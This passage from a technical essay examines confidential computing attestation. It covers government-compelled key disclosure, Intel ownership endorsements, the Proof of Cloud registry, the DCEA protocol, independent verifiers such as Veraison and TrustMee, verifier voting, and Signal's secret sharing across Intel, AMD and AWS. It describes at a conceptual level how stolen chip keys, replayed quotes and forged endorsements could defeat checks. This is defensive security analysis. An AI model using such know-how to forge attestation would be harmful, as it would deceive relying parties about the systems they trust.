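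These terms give the government no right as a shareholder to see a signing key, and it doesn't need shares to seek a court order. Informal pressure is harder to rule out, since President Trump had publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks before the deal. But the government could already apply such pressure through subsidies and export licences, and as a shareholder it would now lose money if a scandal drove away Intel's customers.

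A state that owns a vendor can use it to spy on the vendor's customers, as the CIA and West German intelligence did with Crypto AG. They secretly bought the Swiss maker of cipher machines in 1970, and for decades they sold other governments machines whose messages they could read. Intel's customers, by contrast, know about the US government's stake, and the government does not control the company. The stake is a reason for a foreign government to ask more questions, but it is not evidence that anyone has tampered with attestation.

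### Making compelled disclosure expensive

Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, sees confidential computing as a way to make forced disclosure too difficult and risky. An administrator who receives a warrant can copy a virtual machine's memory with ordinary tools, but if the machine runs in a TEE, the provider would have to develop an attack on its own product, involve more staff and risk its reputation if one of them talked.

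A company can also cite the expense of complying when it contests an order in court. When US judges decide whether the All Writs Act allows them to compel a third party to help, they consider how heavy a burden the order would impose. Apple made this argument by estimating how many engineers and weeks the work would take. A provider that can copy memory in five minutes cannot argue the same.

How much work a TEE adds to meeting a state's demand depends on what the state asks for. Skilled people need weeks to write and test altered firmware the first time, but can then adapt it for other customers with little effort. A chip maker could issue a false certificate in minutes, because its servers already sign certificates routinely. Leaving a stolen key off a revocation list takes no work. Glaze's argument is therefore strongest when the state makes demands only of a cloud provider, and weakest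 when it makes them of the firm that holds the root key.

Secrecy orders weaken the argument further. Glaze counts on the fear of whistleblowers, but a secrecy order makes whistleblowing illegal and gives the company a lawful reason to stay silent. If customers never find out, the company's reputation does not suffer. The Ritual engineer adds that the argument depends on a particular legal and business setting and may not hold for a server in another country.

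Secret orders sometimes leak. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, under a law that forbids recipients to reveal such orders. Newspapers reported it within weeks, and Apple then withdrew its strongest form of encryption from new British users. But the public can't tell from this case how many other orders have stayed secret. A relying party should treat a TEE as good protection against casual or bulk demands, but weak protection against a state that targets one particular agent and has authority over both the chip maker and the cloud provider.

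### A Chinese processor with its own root

A state that doesn't want to depend on American firms can support a processor whose certificates lead to a domestic root certificate. In China, Hygon makes such processors. Its server chips descend from AMD's first Zen design, which AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. The US government put Hygon under export restrictions in 2019.

Hygon's confidential virtual machines use China Secure Virtualization (CSV), the company's counterpart to AMD's SEV, with Chinese national encryption standards. A Hygon root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key belonging to the chip. The chip's key certifies another key on the platform, which signs the attestation report. Verifiers can download the certificates from Hygon's server, and the open-source verifier Trustee can check the reports.

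A Chinese bank that uses Hygon's chips depends on Hygon rather than a US vendor, so it no longer has to worry that a US court will obtain its processors' keys or that the US government will have their certificates revoked. But China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and keep it secret, so a foreign company that accepts a Hygon quote faces the same five risks from the Chinese government. Relying on Hygon may be a good exchange for the bank, since the Chinese state can already reach it in other ways, but it probably isn't for the foreign company.

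The domestic root also covers only the processor, so a bank that ran its agent's model on an NVIDIA GPU would need to replace the GPU too, with a Chinese accelerator that can attest itself.

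## Signed statements of who holds the machine

An attestation quote from a guarded data centre can look the same as one from an attacker's workbench. Since TEE.fail, a relying party has needed something besides the quote to tell the two apart.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, treats custody as a separate claim from the isolation and measurement of a program. Custody covers who controls the machine and whether they protect it from tampering. Chip makers supply isolation and measurement, but they cannot see where a processor goes after the sale, so somebody else has to vouch for custody.

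A firm that rents servers directly from Google knows whose machines it uses because it has a contract with Google. The company in the payment example has no such contract and deals instead with the software firm, which could have moved the agent to a server in its own office. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a similar problem for health institutes that pool patient data to train a model on a server run by someone else.

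The simplest remedy is for cloud providers to publicly list the Platform Provisioning ID of each of their processors, so that a relying party could look up the ID associated with a quote. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues proposed this in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*. Intel has since built its own scheme on a different identifier, the PIID, which a server's owner can replace.

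### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that the server with a given PIID belongs to a named owner. An Intel white paper from December 2025 presents POEs as a way for remote parties to establish who physically controls the hardware. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specified the format in July. All three authors work at Intel. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the IETF, so the details may still change.

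The scheme has five steps:

1. The owner records the permanent ID of every processor it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it generates a PIID, and Intel signs a manifest showing which processors that PIID covers.
3. The owner, or someone acting for it, compares the manifest with the inventory and signs an endorsement containing the PIID and the owner's name.
4. The verifier checks the endorsement's signature and dates, then compares its PIID with the one in the evidence, which must match exactly.
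5. If they match, the verifier adds the owner's name to its verdict, and the relying party decides whether that owner is good enough.

The endorsement names the owner, preferably by an internet domain such as csp.example. It doesn't include an address or mention locks or guards. If the company receives an endorsement that names Google, it has to infer how the machine is physically protected from what it knows about Google's data centres.

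The PIID stays the same when the owner installs a firmware update, so cloud providers can patch their servers without signing new endorsements. An endorsement shows anyone who receives it who owns the server with that PIID. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to consider whether they can accept that disclosure before giving endorsements to parties they don't trust.

### The issuer may not be the owner

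The party that signs an endorsement is its issuer. Bronk and colleagues separate the issuer from the owner so that a cloud provider or a provisioning service can sign on an owner's behalf. They define no central authority for issuers, so each relying party has to decide whose signatures to accept and obtain those issuers' root certificates separately.

A relying party can be misled about who holds a machine if it doesn't check who issued the endorsement. Suppose a company accepts endorsements from both Google and a small hosting firm. The hosting firm could sign an endorsement that names Google as the owner of the firm's own server. The signature would be valid, the PIID would match, and the verifier would return Google's name. The draft recommends that verifiers also report the issuer, but the company's own policy must require that any endorsement naming Google be issued by Google.

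### Five years by default, and no way to cancel one endorsement

Every endorsement must have a start date and an end date. The draft sets no maximum length, but it tells issuers to keep the period short and suggests renewing endorsements when Intel raises the TCB version. Intel's tool for generating endorsements defaults to five years.

The scheme gives an issuer no way to revoke a single endorsement. The issuer can revoke the certificate of the key that signed it, using an ordinary revocation list or OCSP, but this cancels every other endorsement under that certificate. Bronk and colleagues therefore suggest a separate intermediate certificate authority for each fleet, customer or batch. An endorsement can also contain a web address for its replacement, but the verifier is not required to check it.

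In *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (2026), the forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the generator's first release. This release reads PIIDs from quotes, PCK certificates and registration manifests, reads the processors' permanent IDs from the manifests, and writes the results to a file. The announcement does not list signing among the release's functions, although the July draft describes a generator that produces complete endorsements. An owner using this release would probably need other software to sign the endorsements.

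Before that release, the Ritual engineer blamed slow adoption on Intel more than on server operators. Intel has described a later version that would include the endorsement in the quote. An operator who now builds a system to distribute endorsements as separate files might soon have to replace it.

### A key stolen in month 2

Suppose a data centre registers a multi-package server in month 0 and signs an endorsement that is valid until month 60. The server's PCK certificate is valid for seven years, until month 84. In month 2, an insider extracts the PCK. The operator becomes suspicious and resets the platform in month 6.

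The reset gives the server a new PCK and a new PIID, so the server needs a new endorsement. The thief cannot forge quotes under the new PIID.

The thief still has the old PCK, its certificate and a copy of the old endorsement, which any party that received it could have passed on. The certificate and the endorsement both contain the old PIID, so they still match each other. Unless somebody revokes something, the outcome depends on what the relying party demands:

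| The relying party accepts | Forged quote in months 2–6 | Months 6–60 | Months 60–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any genuine Intel platform | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Any platform with an endorsement that is in date | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Only platforms on the owner's current list | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Bronk and colleagues write that a reset "naturally orphans" the endorsements for the old PIID, and the Ritual engineer concludes that those endorsements become invalid. This is true of the server itself, since if the operator resets and sells it, the buyer's quotes will contain the new PIID and will not match the old endorsements. But a thief who copied the key before the reset can keep using the old PIID. The engineer claims that the forged quotes would then fail, which is true only if verifiers compare them with the owner's current endorsements. The draft does not require this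 comparison.

Intel can stop all the forgeries in the table by revoking the old PCK certificate, which also protects relying parties that never ask for an endorsement. But the operator has to report the theft first, and verifiers that use saved revocation lists may keep accepting the certificate for up to 30 days after Intel revokes it.

The issuer can invalidate the old endorsement without Intel by revoking the certificate behind it. If that certificate covers 5,000 servers, the issuer must then replace the endorsements of the other 4,999. If each batch of 20 servers had its own certificate, it would have to replace only 19. The issuer should also switch to a new signing key, because the format allows an issuer to renew a key's certificate without re-signing the endorsements. A new certificate for the old key would make the thief's endorsement valid again.

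Shorter-lived endorsements would limit the damage without revocation. If the operator renewed them monthly and stopped renewing the old one at the reset, the forgeries would fail by month 7 at a relying party that required an endorsement. But if the operator didn't discover the theft, it would keep renewing the endorsement, and the thief could keep using it.

Someone could also remove the whole server. Flashbots points out that a stolen machine keeps its PIID if nobody resets it, so it can keep producing quotes that match its endorsement until the endorsement expires or somebody revokes it. *Mind the Gap*, a workshop paper (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), adds that a dishonest operator could deliberately move an endorsed machine out of the data centre. An endorsement records the owner's inventory on the day of signing, and its value afterwards depends on how carefully the owner tracks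 its machines.

### Proof of Cloud: witnesses instead of the owner

A POE needs an owner who is willing to sign. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain and privacy projects, is building a registry for servers whose owners can't or won't sign. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced the alliance in their responses to TEE.fail, and Phala also backs it. zkVerify (2025), a service that checks cryptographic proofs for blockchains, announced in December that it had joined.

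The registry links a server's hardware ID to the facility that houses it. According to zkVerify, several members check and sign each entry, and nobody can delete an entry afterwards. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* compares the record to a car's vehicle identification number. The alliance plans three levels of checking:

| Level | Method | Status in the Ritual engineer's 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People verify that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control | Operating |
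| 2 | A cryptographic link between the TEE's evidence and the provider's TPM | Not deployed |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring | Not deployed |

Level 1 requires people who don't work for the server's owner to verify each processor individually, which the Ritual engineer considers impractical at scale. The alliance's website already accepted quotes and checked them through services run by Phala and Nillion, but outsiders could not yet query the registry itself, so they had to accept the website's answer.

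A witness can establish that a machine was in a certain building on a certain day, but not whether a previous owner had copied its key or whether somebody moved it afterwards. On an Intel multi-package server, the witnesses could ask the operator to reset the platform while they watched and then register the new identity. This would shut out anyone with the old key if the registry had never listed the old identity. If it had, the alliance would have to add an entry withdrawing that identity, because nobody can delete entries, and verifiers would have to check for the withdrawal.

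### Data Center Execution Assurance

Level 2 would use a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues at Flashbots and universities in Munich and London developed it in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). The verifier receives two signed quotes about one machine. Intel's key chain supports the TDX quote, and the data centre's owner certifies the TPM that supports the other.

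On an ordinary cloud machine, the TDX quote and the virtual TPM's quote both contain measurements of the virtual machine's start-up. The verifier compares them, and a mismatch suggests that the quotes came from different machines. The provider runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, so the check relies on the provider's honesty.

A rented bare-metal server is a harder case because the tenant installs the hypervisor and all other host software. The tenant could run the agent's virtual machine on a server at home and forward its TPM requests to a server in the cloud. The quotes would all be authentic, but they would describe two different machines.

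To prevent this, DCEA has to tie the TPM's key to the host software and to the confidential machine:

1. As the server starts, another Intel technology, Trusted Execution Technology, measures the firmware, the kernel and the virtual TPM program, and records the results in the server's physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM seals the key that signs TPM quotes, so the host can use the key only if those measurements match an approved set.
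3. The confidential machine puts a hash of the corresponding public key in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier sends fresh nonces, checks both signatures and confirms that the hash and the overlapping measurements agree.

Flashbots adds that a verifier could send its challenges at the same time and set a time limit for the answers, which would help expose requests forwarded over a long distance.

Rezabek and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, DCEA works like an ideal TEE that can attest its own location, even if all the host's software is hostile. They also built it on Google's bare-metal TDX servers. But they assume that the attacker cannot forge hardware signatures, so the proof does not cover somebody who can forge Intel's with an extracted PCK. That attacker would still need a matching quote from a TPM that the provider had certified.

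DCEA reveals more than a POE because it also measures the hypervisor. A POE can show that Google owns a server, but not whether an administrator has replaced its hypervisor to spy on the virtual machine's memory access patterns. However, DCEA requires the provider to give customers access to the TPM and support measured start-up. Not all providers do, and some may not want to reveal details of their platforms.

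### Who must cooperate, and whom the company trusts

| | Platform Ownership Endorsement | Proof of Cloud, Level 1 | DCEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | The owner or its issuer, and Intel for the manifest | Alliance members, and someone who can give them access to the machine | The provider, which must certify and expose its TPMs |
| Whose word the company adds | The issuer's | The members who signed the entry | The provider's |
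| What it learns | Who owns the machine | Where the machine was when members checked it | Which provider houses the machine and, on bare metal, what host software it started |
| Whose root it still needs | Intel's | Intel's or AMD's | Intel's |

All three make an attack harder for an outsider. If the company requires an endorsement from Google, a thief needs the key of a server that Google has endorsed, rather than that of any server. To get one, the thief needs either help from someone inside a data centre or a server that has left one.

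None of them protects the company from Intel. The PIID is in the PCK certificate, which Intel signs. If a court or an intruder made Intel certify a false PCK, the certificate could contain the PIID of a real Google server, and Google's genuine endorsement would then match the forged quote. A Proof of Cloud entry for the same server would have the same weakness, because the registry also relies on an identifier from evidence backed by the chip maker's key. Under DCEA, the forger would also need a suitable TPM quote, but Rezabek and colleagues explicitly assume the chip maker is honest.

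With an endorsement, the company therefore needs both Intel and Google to be honest. Google's signature is still useful because it covers who holds the machine, while Intel's covers the processor, and neither firm could make the other's statement from its own knowledge.

### No equivalent from AMD

AMD has not announced an equivalent of POE, according to the Ritual engineer. Flashbots sees nothing in the design that only Intel could build, so AMD or a cloud provider could sign similar statements about AMD chip IDs. But a Milan chip's ID and the seed behind its signing key are permanent. An Intel operator can use a reset to give a chip a new identity before selling it, while a provider selling a Milan chip would have to withdraw the signed statement instead.

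AMD's closest existing feature is the VLEK, which identifies the provider but not the machine and is available only to cloud providers. A small host with ten AMD servers would have to rely on something like the Proof of Cloud registry, which accepts AMD hardware as well as Intel's.

DCEA does not currently work on AMD's confidential machines because SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, which leaves too little in its reports to compare with the TPM. Flashbots suggests approximating the missing registers by putting hashes of the remaining software in the measured start-up command.

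### Whether this only returns trust to the data centre

The reader who asked the Ritual engineer whether everyone should just trust the big clouds also felt that the second half of the post dismissed the problems raised in the first. The engineer had warned that governments can compel cloud providers, and then recommended relying on those providers' signatures.

The engineer replied that an operator's endorsement addresses the physical attacks, because the operator vouches that the machine is in a data centre and not in an attacker's hands. The engineer conceded that relying on a few large clouds concentrates trust, and offered POE and Proof of Cloud as ways for others to endorse machines. The engineer also conceded that neither scheme helps against a government with authority over the operator, and thought that protection against such a government would require hardware that resists physical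 attacks by itself.

The objection is correct about where the trust ends up, and Flashbots acknowledges that it wants to make existing trust in cloud providers visible, not remove it. Blockchain projects reached a similar conclusion in practice. Every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join, beyond requiring a valid quote, or began doing so afterwards.

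The better argument for POE is that it gives customers more operators to choose from. A European host such as OVH could sign endorsements on the same terms as Google. A company worried about American court orders could then require an endorsement from a host outside the United States, although Intel is still an American firm.

But smaller hosts may be less safe. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider that carried out a physical attack would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That is plausible if Google could steal only a single payment password, but much less so if a hypothetical host earns $2 million a year and houses agents whose wallets hold $20 million. A relying party that accepts small hosts should therefore limit how much money an agent on their machines can move.

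## Verification services that the chip maker does not run

The company in the payment example can get a verdict on the agent from the cloud provider, which would be judging its own machine, or from the chip maker, which would be judging its own chip. Intel Trust Authority avoids the first conflict of interest but not the second. An independent verifier, which belongs to neither firm, stores the chip makers' root certificates, collects reference values, checks evidence against a policy and signs the verdict with its own key.

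Two open-source projects, Veraison and Trustee, provide software for running a verification service independently of the chip maker. Both still rely on chip makers' certificates and revocation lists, which limits what they can detect.

### One appraisal in Veraison and Trustee

Suppose the software firm runs its agent on an AMD server and the company uses a Veraison service to check it. Raman (2025), in *Remote Attestation in the Cloud With Veraison*, presented Oracle's work on checking AMD reports this way. Together with the documentation from Veraison, the slides give these steps:

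1. Before any check, the service's operator loads AMD's root and intermediate certificates, along with the launch measurement and firmware version that the agent's machine should report.
2. The company opens a session with a nonce, and the agent's machine returns a signed report containing it.
3. Veraison reads the report and uses its contents to look up the matching certificates and reference values.
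4. It verifies the signature and compares the reported values with the stored ones.
5. It signs a result, which the company checks with the service's public key.

The result contains an overall status and eight scores for different aspects of the machine. In Raman's sample, the status is "affirming", the best rating, but only the hardware and the secrecy of running memory have positive scores. The other six scores, including the one for the programs that the machine runs, are zero, which means the verifier gives no verdict on those aspects. A company that read only the overall status could release the password without any verdict on the agent's code. It should also require a positive score for programs or check the launch measurement itself.

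According to NVIDIA, Trustee divides the work among three services. One stores reference values, another checks the evidence against them, and a key broker releases the secret if the policy allows it. The company could store the payment password in Trustee for the agent to retrieve. By default, the broker rejects any request without valid evidence from a TEE. The default rule does not check whether the firmware is current, so the company would need to add a rule that releases the password only for an affirming result.

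The GPU's evidence still goes to NVIDIA by default. Red Hat sells its own build of Trustee, which also uses NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, according to Red Hat's *Discover*. Red Hat offers GPU attestation only as a preview, outside its production support.

For a payment agent, the company would also have to run a verifier itself or find a firm that runs one well. According to Veraison's documentation, its Docker deployment is not secure enough for production. Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips, runs a public Veraison service that accepts 12 evidence formats, but Arm's *Use the verification service* calls it experimental and presents it as a verifier for emulated Arm machines.

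### A replayed quote that Veraison accepted

An independent verifier can have its own faults. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) tested Veraison with the record of an AI agent's action. An investigator would distrust the software that writes such a record, so Sokolov tied the record to a TPM. The TPM, emulated in software, stored a hash of one tool call's outcome and signed a quote covering that hash.

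Veraison accepted the unaltered record and rejected it when Sokolov changed the outcome or one byte of the signature. But it also accepted an old quote that Sokolov submitted in a new session, because its code for this kind of TPM evidence checked the signature and the measurements but never compared the quote's nonce with the session's. The verdict still included the session's nonce, so a relying party that checked the verdict for it would not have noticed the problem.

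An attacker could exploit this by saving a quote from a healthy agent, tampering with the agent and presenting the saved quote. Sokolov reported the flaw and fixed it with a one-line change and an extra policy rule. Veraison's other TPM code had the same flaw, but its code for AMD SEV-SNP compared nonces, so the AMD appraisal described above would have caught a replay.

Operators also need to know which version of the verifier they are running. NVIDIA warns that the setup file for Trustee 0.21.0 downloads the newest components unless the operator edits it, and those may not be the ones in version 0.21.0. Two firms that believe they run the same verifier could therefore be running different code.

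### TrustMee: evidence that names its own checking code

Each kind of evidence needs its own checking code. Trustee has 11 modules for this, and it treats a plain TDX quote and a TDX quote combined with Azure's virtual TPM as different platforms. These modules process data that an attacker may have written, and a flaw in one could let the attacker take over the whole verifier. Operators therefore have a reason to support few platforms, which makes it harder for a new chip maker to gain acceptance.

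*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a verifier with no platform-specific code. Instead, the agent's machine names the program that can check its evidence. This program is a WebAssembly component, in a format that web browsers use to run untrusted code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. The verifier gets the component from its own cache, the request or a public registry. It runs the component on the evidence, receives a list of claims and compares them with reference values.

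TrustMee lets a machine choose the software component that checks it, but separates running that component from trusting its output. The verifier will run any component, but it limits the computation of one from an unknown signer and gives it no network access. The verifier also computes the component's hash and adds it to the verdict, along with the signer's public key if there is one. For the output to be trusted, the appraisal policy must list that hash or signer as acceptable.

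The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the component's output. Otherwise, a malicious component could report that it had checked a genuine TDX machine, and the verifier would apply the TDX rules to fabricated claims.

A policy that lists one exact hash prevents an attacker from restoring an older, flawed version of the component, but someone has to update the policy after every release. A policy that lists a signer accepts new versions automatically, but it also accepts old ones until their signatures expire or the signer revokes them.

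The researchers converted Trustee's code for AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX into components and ran each check 50 times. With the component already loaded, the AMD check took 3.67 times as long as Trustee's normal one, or 1.47 times as long (less than 3 milliseconds extra) when the verifier's own code did the cryptography. The TDX and SGX checks took about three times as long as ordinary code using the same library. They were 3.3% and 6.7% faster than Trustee's checks only because the researchers had switched to a faster library. Preparing a new component for its first use added about half a second for AMD and a quarter of a second for TDX. These delays are small for an agent that attests every few minutes.

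TrustMee can also check the software that runs on the hardware. One component reads the policy that controls which containers and commands a host may start inside a confidential machine. Trustee currently shows only a hash of that policy, while TrustMee lists the permitted containers. The company in the payment example could use this list to confirm that the host can start only the approved agent.

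TrustMee reduces maintenance because a platform's developer publishes one component instead of asking every verifier to update. It also limits the damage from bugs, since a faulty component can affect verdicts only for its own platform. That protection depends on the sandbox confining each component, however, and the compiler it relies on has had two known flaws that could have let code escape.

The design by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues does not reduce dependence on the chip maker and could increase it. They expect makers such as Intel to write and sign the components for their own chips, and they assume that the maker's hardware and certificates are sound. If a relying party accepts any component signed by Intel, Intel can change the checking rules as well as certify the chips. The relying party could prevent such changes by accepting only a component whose hash matches a version that an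 outside expert has reviewed.

### Common formats and how far the makers use them

Verifiers could share more of their work if makers published data in the same formats. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a format called CoRIM for reference values and endorsements. A maker, distributor or owner can use a CoRIM file to state what a machine should report and to add facts such as test results. The verifier records who made each claim. If a machine reports a firmware hash that also appears in the maker's file, the verifier records that the maker agrees with the claim. A policy could also require agreement from another party, such as an auditor.

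CoRIM was still a draft in July 2026. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a format for signed claims about a device, is an internet standard. Veraison, Trustee and TrustMee all issue verdicts in the EAT Attestation Result format, which is based on EAT and is still a draft.

The three makers have adopted these formats only in part. Intel's quotes and AMD's reports still use the firms' own binary layouts, and NVIDIA's GPUs use another protocol. For reference values, the draft *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) adapts CoRIM to Intel products, including those with SGX and TDX. It can express a rule such as "version 7 or higher", while basic CoRIM would require an exact match. But the draft was due to expire in May 2026, and it does not oblige Intel to publish anything in the format. There is also a draft for AMD SEV-SNP, and Raman built a tool that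 lets users generate the reference values themselves.

NVIDIA publishes CoRIM files, but not for the chips that run AI models. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists three generations of its ConnectX network adapters and the BlueField-3 network processor. The files follow draft 6 of the format, but the July draft was number 11.

The makers have cooperated more closely on verdicts. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a common result format for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure, so that a relying party can read verdicts from several verifiers without separate software for each. The result can show whether the CPU and GPU evidence is tied together. It also includes the version of Intel's collateral the verifier used, so the relying party could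 see whether one verifier had used older data than another.

### How hard organisations find verification

*Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC, sponsored by the Confidential Computing Consortium. Of those surveyed, 84.5% named validating attestation chains as a challenge, more than any other problem. They also named inconsistent approaches among cloud providers, which lock customers in (68.2%), and a lack of standardisation (62.2%). Only 21.3% mentioned slower performance.

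Unmitigated Risk cites this survey. Respondents could choose several answers, so the figure shows how many consider validation a challenge, not how many rank it first. Only 18% of the organisations used confidential computing in production, while 57% were testing it, so many of the answers probably reflect trials or expectations. The sponsor promotes the technology and has little reason to exaggerate its difficulty in general, but the result supports the sponsor's campaign for standards.

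The Confidential Computing Consortium has taken that campaign to two governments. It asked the US standards institute, NIST, to define "Confidential AI" assurance levels, which AI providers could use to show they are technically unable to access users' data. It asked the British government to standardise attestation reports across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA and so create a "unified root of trust" for the country's AI sector.

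A common report format would remove much of the checking code that TrustMee is meant to contain. Each report would still depend on a key certified by the maker of the chip that produced it, so the roots of trust would remain separate. The assurance levels would help buyers if each level specified which attackers a provider had to withstand. After TEE.fail, a provider whose staff can open the server should not be able to claim that it is "technically unable" to read the data just because its software blocks access.

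### Acceptance when three of five verifiers agree

The company could depend less on any one verifier by asking five independent firms to check each quote and releasing the password when at least three approve. Two corrupt verifiers could not get a false quote accepted, and they could not block an honest agent because the other three approvals would be enough. In general, with *n* verifiers and a threshold of *k*, an attacker needs to control *k* verifiers to force acceptance and *n* − *k* + 1 to prevent it, which is three in both cases here.

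Voting also helps with honest mistakes. If each verifier has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad quote, the chance that at least three do so is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

This is about 43 times lower than with a single verifier, but only if the verifiers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a thief extracts a server's PCK and forges a quote before anyone discovers the theft. All five verifiers trace the certificates to the same Intel root and check the same revocation list, which does not yet include the stolen key, so they all accept the forged quote even though each one works correctly.

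| What goes wrong | One verifier | Three of five |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker controls one verifier | Accepts if it is the one in use | Rejects |
| An attacker controls two verifiers | Accepts if either is the one in use | Rejects |
| Two verifiers are offline | Stops if either is the one in use | Continues |
| All verifiers run code that ignores the nonce | Accepts a replayed quote | Accepts a replayed quote |
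| A thief uses a stolen, unrevoked key | Accepts | Accepts |
| The maker certifies a false key | Accepts | Accepts |

The company could protect itself against shared software flaws by choosing verifiers with different code, but it should still check which libraries they have in common. Adding more verifiers would not protect it from the last two failures, because every verifier needs the maker's certificates to recognise a genuine chip.

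Voting among verifiers can make a revocation less effective. When Intel revoked the key behind the TEE.fail bot, some verifiers could still have been using saved copies of the old revocation list. If three of the five had the old list and two had the new one, the bot's quote would have passed by three votes to two. A company that used only one of the two up-to-date verifiers would have rejected the quote.

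The company should therefore have every verifier apply the newest revocation list instead of putting revocation to a vote. Intel signs each list, so the verifier with the newest one can send it to the others as proof, and a corrupt verifier could not invent a revocation without forging Intel's signature. Votes are better suited to questions that require judgement, such as whether a new measurement belongs to an agent worth trusting.

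### What a verifier can add to its verdict

Independent verifiers can keep copies of the chip makers' data. *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard co-written by an AMD engineer, describes how verifiers can request this data. An intermediary can collect reference values and endorsements from several makers and return them together. A verifier can also ask for the original files from each source to check that the intermediary has not altered or omitted anything. Each response repeats the request it answers, which stops a cache from substituting the response to a different request.

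If NVIDIA's service were slow or refused a customer, that customer could use the intermediary's copy, as long as NVIDIA's licence allowed it. NVIDIA would also see requests from the intermediary rather than from each customer. But under the draft, each answer has an expiry time, after which verifiers must not treat any part of it as valid, even if it comes from a copy. An expired copy is still worth keeping as a record of what the chip maker had published on a given day.

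Verifiers could also put these copies in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. Apple does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build in a log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match an entry.

A log of revocation lists and OCSP answers would make it easier to catch a maker that gave its customers contradictory answers, because anyone could compare the signed entries without the customers having to find each other first. Anyone comparing entries would have to allow for ordinary delays, since a certificate can be good at 9:00 and revoked at 10:00. The log could not reveal a stolen key that the maker had left off every list, because all the entries would agree.

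A verifier can protect its customers from some of these omissions by being stricter than the maker. It can use Intel's early TCB table instead of the default one, refuse AMD firmware below a certain version, or require an ownership endorsement from the owner's current list. However, it will then reject some honest operators who have not yet installed an update. Such rules also have no effect in a majority vote if only two of the five verifiers apply them, so a company that wants them should require approval from a strict verifier.

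A strict verifier is most useful when a whole generation of chips comes into doubt. When researchers published the Milan seed extraction, for example, an independent verifier could have removed AMD's Milan root the same day and protected all its customers, including those who had not followed the research. AMD has a commercial reason not to withdraw the Milan certificates because its customers bought those servers. A verifier that sells only verdicts does not have this conflict, but it could lose subscribers who run Milan machines.

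A verifier could also be more lenient than the maker. If NVIDIA revoked a group of GPUs under pressure from a government, the signatures on their certificates would still be mathematically valid, and a verifier could ignore the revocation. The verifier would need good evidence that the revocation was political, since NVIDIA would use the same mechanism to revoke chips with stolen keys.

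## Splitting trust across several makers, and open chip designs

Five verifiers that all check an Intel quote still depend on one Intel root. A system can reduce that dependence by dividing a secret among chips from different makers, so that breaking one maker's chips isn't enough to steal it. Engineers at the messaging service Signal designed such a system to help users recover their keys after losing a phone.

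### A secret divided among Intel, AMD and AWS

If Signal kept a readable copy of a user's key, it could decrypt that user's data. It can instead protect the stored key with a PIN, but a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so the system has to limit the number of guesses, even when the attacker controls the server. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* that earlier systems relied on a single type of secure hardware to enforce this limit, so anyone who broke that type could recover many users' keys.

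The Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3) design uses three groups of servers. One runs in Intel SGX enclaves on Microsoft Azure, another in AMD SEV-SNP machines on Google Cloud, and the third in Nitro Enclaves on AWS. The user's phone checks each group's attestation before using it.

The design relies on secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until someone has enough of them. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. The phone picks two random digits, 4 and 9, as the first two shares, then sets the third to 4 so that they add up to 17, which ends in 7. A thief with only the first two shares learns nothing about the secret, because the third share could be any digit, and so could the secret. Real shares are much longer but work the same way.

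The phone also has to lock each share with the PIN without showing the PIN to any server:

1. Each server group creates a random key *k* for the user.
2. The phone converts the PIN into a number *H*, disguises it with a random exponent *r*, and sends *H*^*r*.
3. The server returns *H*^(*rk*). The phone removes *r*, which leaves *H*^*k*, and uses this value to unlock that group's share.
4. The phone combines the three shares into the secret.

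The protocol hides both the PIN and the result of each guess from the servers. Each group counts the requests and deletes its key *k* after a fixed number. If each group allows ten requests and a guess needs all three groups, an attacker gets ten guesses. If a guess needed only two groups, the 30 requests allowed across the three groups would be enough for 15 guesses.

### What an attacker has to break

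According to Connell and colleagues, an attacker who has broken two of the three TEE types and their clouds still cannot recover a user's secret. An attacker who has broken all three must still guess the PIN, but with no server limiting the guesses, they would find a four-digit PIN almost at once.

A stolen Intel PCK would therefore give an attacker much less than it did in the attacks on blockchain networks. When a new server joins one of Signal's groups, an existing server checks its attestation and sends it the group's data. An insider at Signal with a stolen PCK could probably add a fake Intel server this way, but would get only the Intel group's part of each secret.

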